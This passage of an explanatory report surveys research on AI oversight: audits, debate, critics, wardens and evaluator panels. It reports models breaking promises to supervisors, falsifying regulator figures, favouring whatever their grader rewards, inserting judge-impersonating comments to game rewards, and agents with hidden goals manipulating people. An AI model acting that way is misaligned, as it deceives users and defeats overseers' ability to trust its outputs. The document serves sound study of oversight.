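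Shin also gives a proof that nobody can detect this gap between words and actions from text alone. But the proof defines the gap as the part of a model's behaviour that its text does not predict, and assumes that this part is statistically independent of the text, so the conclusion follows almost immediately. The text did seem to contain some information. In preliminary tests, AI judges that saw only the text classified between 40% and 53% of the same items correctly on average, against about 33% for random guessing. Automatic scoring of the action logs was right at least 95% of the time, so access to the logs mattered much more than the choice of judge.

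### Models that do what their grader rewards

A model can also behave well for reasons that raters cannot observe. One model might keep its promises because its training made it honest, and another because its training made it do whatever scores well. The two will act identically as long as honesty scores well, so raters cannot tell them apart by collecting more examples of good behaviour in such cases.

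Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what models believed about their grader, the automated system that scores outputs during training. They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other copy's said the reverse. If the copies then behaved differently, the researchers could see whose wishes the model followed. They used documents because a model that reads about a grader's preferences in its instructions may recognise that it is being tested.

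The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that aimed only to improve its abilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could then complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
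|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two beliefs grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late version had already broken its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so they did not cause its dishonesty. Documents saying that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more honest, even though they also said that OpenAI's leadership preferred it to finish the task. A second test, in which the model could falsify figures in a report to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

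Højmark and colleagues also tested the model on choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding evaluations and four stages of training, the model increasingly chose the style it believed the grader preferred over the one that users or OpenAI's leadership preferred. When the documents described a conflict that did not involve the grader, the model's behaviour changed comparatively little over training. The trend was clear in some evaluations but weak or mixed in others.

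To check the method, the researchers trained versions of another OpenAI model to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader in three of four evaluations, possibly because the original model already favoured the grader.

The evidence that training made o3 more sensitive to its grader is therefore fairly strong, at least for these kinds of task. The implications for human raters are less clear, because the grader in these experiments was automated and the versions of o3 lacked the safety training that developers normally add before release. But the same reasoning could apply to human raters if a model learned to do whatever they approve of. Good behaviour in front of a rater would then have a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence of how the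 model behaves when nobody is rating it.

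## Giving raters evidence that persuasion cannot supply

Developers can support raters with audits, automatic checks, critics, advisers and extra AI evaluators. Some aids raise the raters' sensitivity, which is their ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Others only change the raters' criterion, which is how readily they accept an answer, so raters accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones, or the reverse. An audit may do neither, but it measures how often raters mistakenly accept wrong answers.

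### Auditing approved outputs

Suppose raters have approved 10,000 answers. The developer draws 400 of them at random and gives them to experts, who have no time limit and can look things up, redo calculations and run code. The experts find that 72 of the 400, or 18%, are wrong, with a 95% interval of about 14% to 22%. The developer should then give each of the other 9,600 answers about an 82% chance of being right, however convincing it sounds.

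The sample has to come from the approved answers, just as an auditor estimating what share of bribery clips are forged has to sample bribery clips.

Breaking the audit results down by type of answer also helps. Suppose 240 of the audited answers were short and factual, with 7 errors, and 160 were long arguments, with 65 errors. An approved short answer then has a 97% chance of being right, and an approved long argument only 59%. If accepting a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the developer should accept the short answers and either reject the long arguments or pay for more checks on them.

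This breakdown also matters for training. If the developer reduces the reward for every approval by 18%, persuasive errors still get the same reward as correct answers, and training will favour them as before. Reducing the reward more for long arguments at least removes some of the reward for answering in the style that fools raters most.

Audit results go out of date as training continues. In the earlier example of repeated training, an audit of the original model would have found that 21% of approved outputs were wrong, but after ten rounds the figure would have been about 52%. An audit will also understate this rate if the experts miss some errors.

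### Checks that ignore how convincing an answer is

A proof checker such as Lean accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, so confident prose can't help a wrong proof pass. Thorough tests check programs in much the same way. Where these checks apply, they greatly raise sensitivity, because the result doesn't depend on what a reader finds plausible.

Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the original question meant. Tests cover only some of the inputs a program might receive, and they can misstate the task. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, a study of debates between models about code, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found mismatches between the tests and the written instructions in a programming benchmark. A check of the final answer alone will also pass a solution that reached the right answer through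 faulty reasoning.

Much work cannot be checked by running a program. Raters have to judge for themselves whether a summary of a long report is fair, whether a research plan is promising, or whether a piece of advice balances two values well. The remaining aids are meant to help them make these judgments.

### Debate and critique

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. Two AI models argue for opposite answers, and a human or a weaker model decides who is right. The hope is that it's harder to lie convincingly than to expose a lie. In a simpler version called critique, one model answers and another looks for flaws.

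Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) reported an early success in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. Judges chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story they could not read. Debaters could read and quote the story. Software marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly, and the researchers told judges to trust only verified quotations. Other judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise.

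Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with a single adviser and 60% with no help. AI judges did worse, at 76%, 54% and 48%. One of the two answers was always right, so judges could not have improved merely by becoming more suspicious, and the gain from debate must be in sensitivity. Selecting more persuasive arguments made the AI judges more accurate in debates and less accurate with a single adviser.

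Much of the benefit may have come from the quotations, which gave judges evidence they otherwise lacked. Raters often have all the relevant evidence and still miss the error, and debate has had less consistent results in those cases.

Two later studies tested people who already had beliefs about the subject. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and asked both groups to judge whether specific claims about the disease were true. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used obscure topics in science and technology, and chose participants so that about half began with a false general belief.

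| Human judges' accuracy | Before and after debate | Before and after a single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues | 41.3%, 57.6% | 51.3%, 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, when judges started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, only 49% of the judges were still right at the end.

The second study is weaker evidence than its 16-point gain makes it appear. The judges made 38 correct judgments out of 92 before the debate and 53 after it. Since they began below chance, a debate that only made them abandon their first opinions and guess would have raised their accuracy to 50%. Their final score is not clearly better than guessing or than the score of those who had a single adviser.

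Raters also tend to know that the model they are judging is usually right, which may make them harder to help. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human judges and describes meaningfully assisting them in that situation as "non-trivial".

### When a critic helps

Elasky and colleagues studied a case closer to ordinary rating, in which the judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer. One AI model proposed an answer to a programming task or visual logic puzzle, a critic model agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct.

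The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In those three, judges endorsed wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before, so they became better at telling the two apart. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal changed few verdicts.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judges checked less themselves after hearing from a critic. Among the correct verdicts that reviewers examined in one of these pairings, the judge had verified the answer itself in 67% to 82% of those reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those reached with one. It had summarised the critic's opinion as testimony when it should have tested it. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but it is plausible that a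 critic helps a rater more by naming an input that makes a program fail, which the rater can run, than by calling the code unreliable, which is one more opinion to trust or distrust.

Critics can also protect a judge during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. (RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of human raters.) Without a critic, the trained model's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its answers contained them.

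The judge stayed accurate for much longer when the researchers trained a critic alongside it. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% when an answer key supplied the reward. More importantly, accuracy then stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so they wouldn't know when to stop training.

The critic was rewarded for convincing the judge that an answer was wrong, whether or not it was. In early runs without a word limit, its objections grew longer and it won on almost every problem. A judge that always sides with the critic has only become more suspicious, and its verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this but left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues think critics will learn to exploit the judge unless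 developers restrict them.

### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The main theoretical objection to debate came out of experiments with human debaters. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that some step must be wrong. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long, sound argument, so the two cases look nearly the same to the judge.

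Barnes and Christiano's simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two secret primes. A dishonest debater claims that the number is prime because it has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater can prove that the number is not prime, so one of those two claims must be false, but identifying which one requires knowing roughly where the secret factors lie. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could probably see through this trick, but say they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying.

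Spot checks provide little evidence about a long argument that a single error would ruin. If such an argument has 1,000 steps and one is wrong, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding the error. A clean result is therefore certain if the argument is sound and 98% likely if it has one error, a likelihood ratio of about 1.02. If the conclusion could fail only when at least 100 of the steps were wrong, the same clean result would have a ratio of at least 8. Debate is therefore more useful for arguments that are short enough to check fully or that still hold despite a few mistakes.

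*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) calls this the main way debate could fail to reach the right answer. One early reply was to make debaters write out the entire argument in a form humans can check, but this gives up much of the efficiency that makes debate attractive.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules of debate so that the critic doesn't have to find the flaw. A prover, Alice, breaks her claim into smaller ones, and an estimator, Bob, gives each a probability. Alice must then pick a probability that she thinks is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If Alice has hidden an error that neither of them can locate, Bob can assign low probabilities to the smaller claims, and she will have no reliable way to show that any of those probabilities is too low.

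They prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without needing much more computing power than she has. An honest Alice can win too, but only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the smaller claims would not greatly change the probability of the main one. (An earlier version defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three of the authors found and corrected the error.)

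The protocol cannot distinguish true unstable arguments from false ones, so it rejects both. This changes the criterion for acceptance, and the protocol will sometimes reject a correct answer that has no stable argument. That may well be the right policy when a wrongful acceptance could be disastrous. It is not known how many important questions have stable arguments, and the proof does not show that training real models would produce debaters who play this well.

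### Wardens for people facing a persuasive model

A third model can also advise someone while another model tries to persuade them. Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Wardens* with 120 people, who each made four decisions and talked to an AI agent before each one. They chose one of two job candidates, one of three investment funds and one of two business plans, and decided how much access to their files a coding assistant should have. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the agent had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the highest fee.

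Half of the design added a warden, a second model that read the conversation and could send the person private warnings. The warden was a weaker model than the agent, and it could not block anything or see the agent's private reasoning.

Agents with a hidden goal succeeded 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. The drop was largest for investments, at 45 percentage points, and smallest for hiring, at 19 points, where it could have been due to chance. In a typical useful warning, the warden pointed out that a website project did not require access to someone's entire home directory.

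The warden also made people warier of honest agents, whose success rate fell by 8.6 points. In the hiring task, for example, it sometimes mistook an ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths for an attempt to steer the decision. So some of the warden's effect was a change of criterion. But a change of criterion alone would have lowered honest agents' success rate by about this much only if nearly everyone had made the right choice with them beforehand, so sensitivity almost certainly rose too.

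Simulations with AI models in place of the people suggest why. Warnings that explained the problem reduced the hidden agents' success by 23 points more than bare alerts did. Even a warden no more capable than the model it protected cut their success from 34.7% to 13.5%, and a warden as capable as the agent cut it to 10.8%. The simulated people followed the warden's advice more closely than real people did, so these figures are better for comparing designs than for predicting the benefit to humans.

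The experiment had as many manipulative agents as honest ones, which makes the warden look more useful than it would be if manipulation were rare. If only 1% of 10,000 conversations involved a manipulative agent and the effects stayed the same, the warden would prevent about 35 bad decisions and spoil about 850 good ones. It would be worth having only if a successful manipulation did at least 24 times as much harm as a spoiled decision. That is possible, since some of the spoiled decisions did little harm. For example, people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder usually offered to share the particular files it needed.

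A warden may also be less useful to raters than to the people in this study. It looks for signs of manipulation, such as appeals to guilt, false urgency and pressure after a refusal. A calm, confident wrong answer may show none of these signs.

### When evaluators share blind spots

Asking several AI evaluators may not catch a persuasive error that one would miss, because models that learned from similar data may find the same wrong answers convincing. When they do, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among independent witnesses. If every evaluator approves the same 5% of wrong answers, their unanimous approval has a likelihood ratio of at most 20, however many evaluators there are.

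Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges after giving some of the judges false background beliefs. When every judge was a copy of the same model, increasing the panel from three to seven did not significantly improve accuracy. After discussion, the accuracy of seven copies fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%, which could be chance, while the accuracy of seven more varied judges rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. The varied judges had different simulated personalities as well as different underlying models, so either could explain the gain. Because the researchers planted the false beliefs, these results show how a shared mistake affects a panel, but are little evidence of how often models share mistakes naturally.

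Discussion can make judges less independent. In panels of three copies, judges who disagreed with the majority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for judges in the majority. A developer who wants several opinions should therefore record each evaluator's verdict before it sees the others.

Some evidence suggests that models are not lenient toward their own answers when they can check them against a source. In *Eval-Pair Matrix*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) altered a fact in a set of passages, such as changing a 48% rise in attendance to 35%. GPT, Grok and Gemini models answered questions from the altered passages, then judged all the answers against the original passages. A judge caught these errors in its own model's answers about as often as the other two judges did, with a difference of 0.5 percentage points.

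This is reassuring about favouritism, but it doesn't show that the judges are independent, since all three could still overlook the same errors. The mistakes also came from doctored passages, not from the models' own misconceptions. A shared misconception would be harder to catch, especially without a document that contradicts it.

### False flags when failures are rare

Extra evaluators can also create more work than reviewers can handle. Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 100 contain a serious failure, and an evaluator catches all 100 but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers would receive about 10,100 flags, 99% of them false. At five minutes per flag, they would spend about 840 hours finding 100 failures, and would probably start dismissing flags without reading them properly.

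*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) describes this happening at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. Its evaluators had flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months. When the team had a second model re-examine those failures, it did not confirm 94% of them, though it may have missed some real ones. The criterion could also change without warning. After a supplier upgraded one of the underlying models, the share of outputs passing the factual accuracy test fell from 97% to 11% in a day.

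The team rewrote the instructions to count only clear and serious failures, chose the best model for each evaluator, and usually ran it several times, raising a flag only if every run found a failure. On 2,482 synthetic test cases, flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while the real failures among them rose from 24 to 43.

The evaluators also caught all 570 examples of severe failure that the team had written to check whether they had become too lenient. But those examples were deliberately unambiguous, and some evaluators were tested on very few. With only 12 examples, a perfect score is compatible with a true catch rate as low as about 74%.

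If each run had an independent 70% chance of noticing a subtle failure, however, all five runs would notice it only 17% of the time, so the rule would let most of them through. Repeated runs of one model are good at removing random false alarms, but they cannot reveal an error that fools the model every time.
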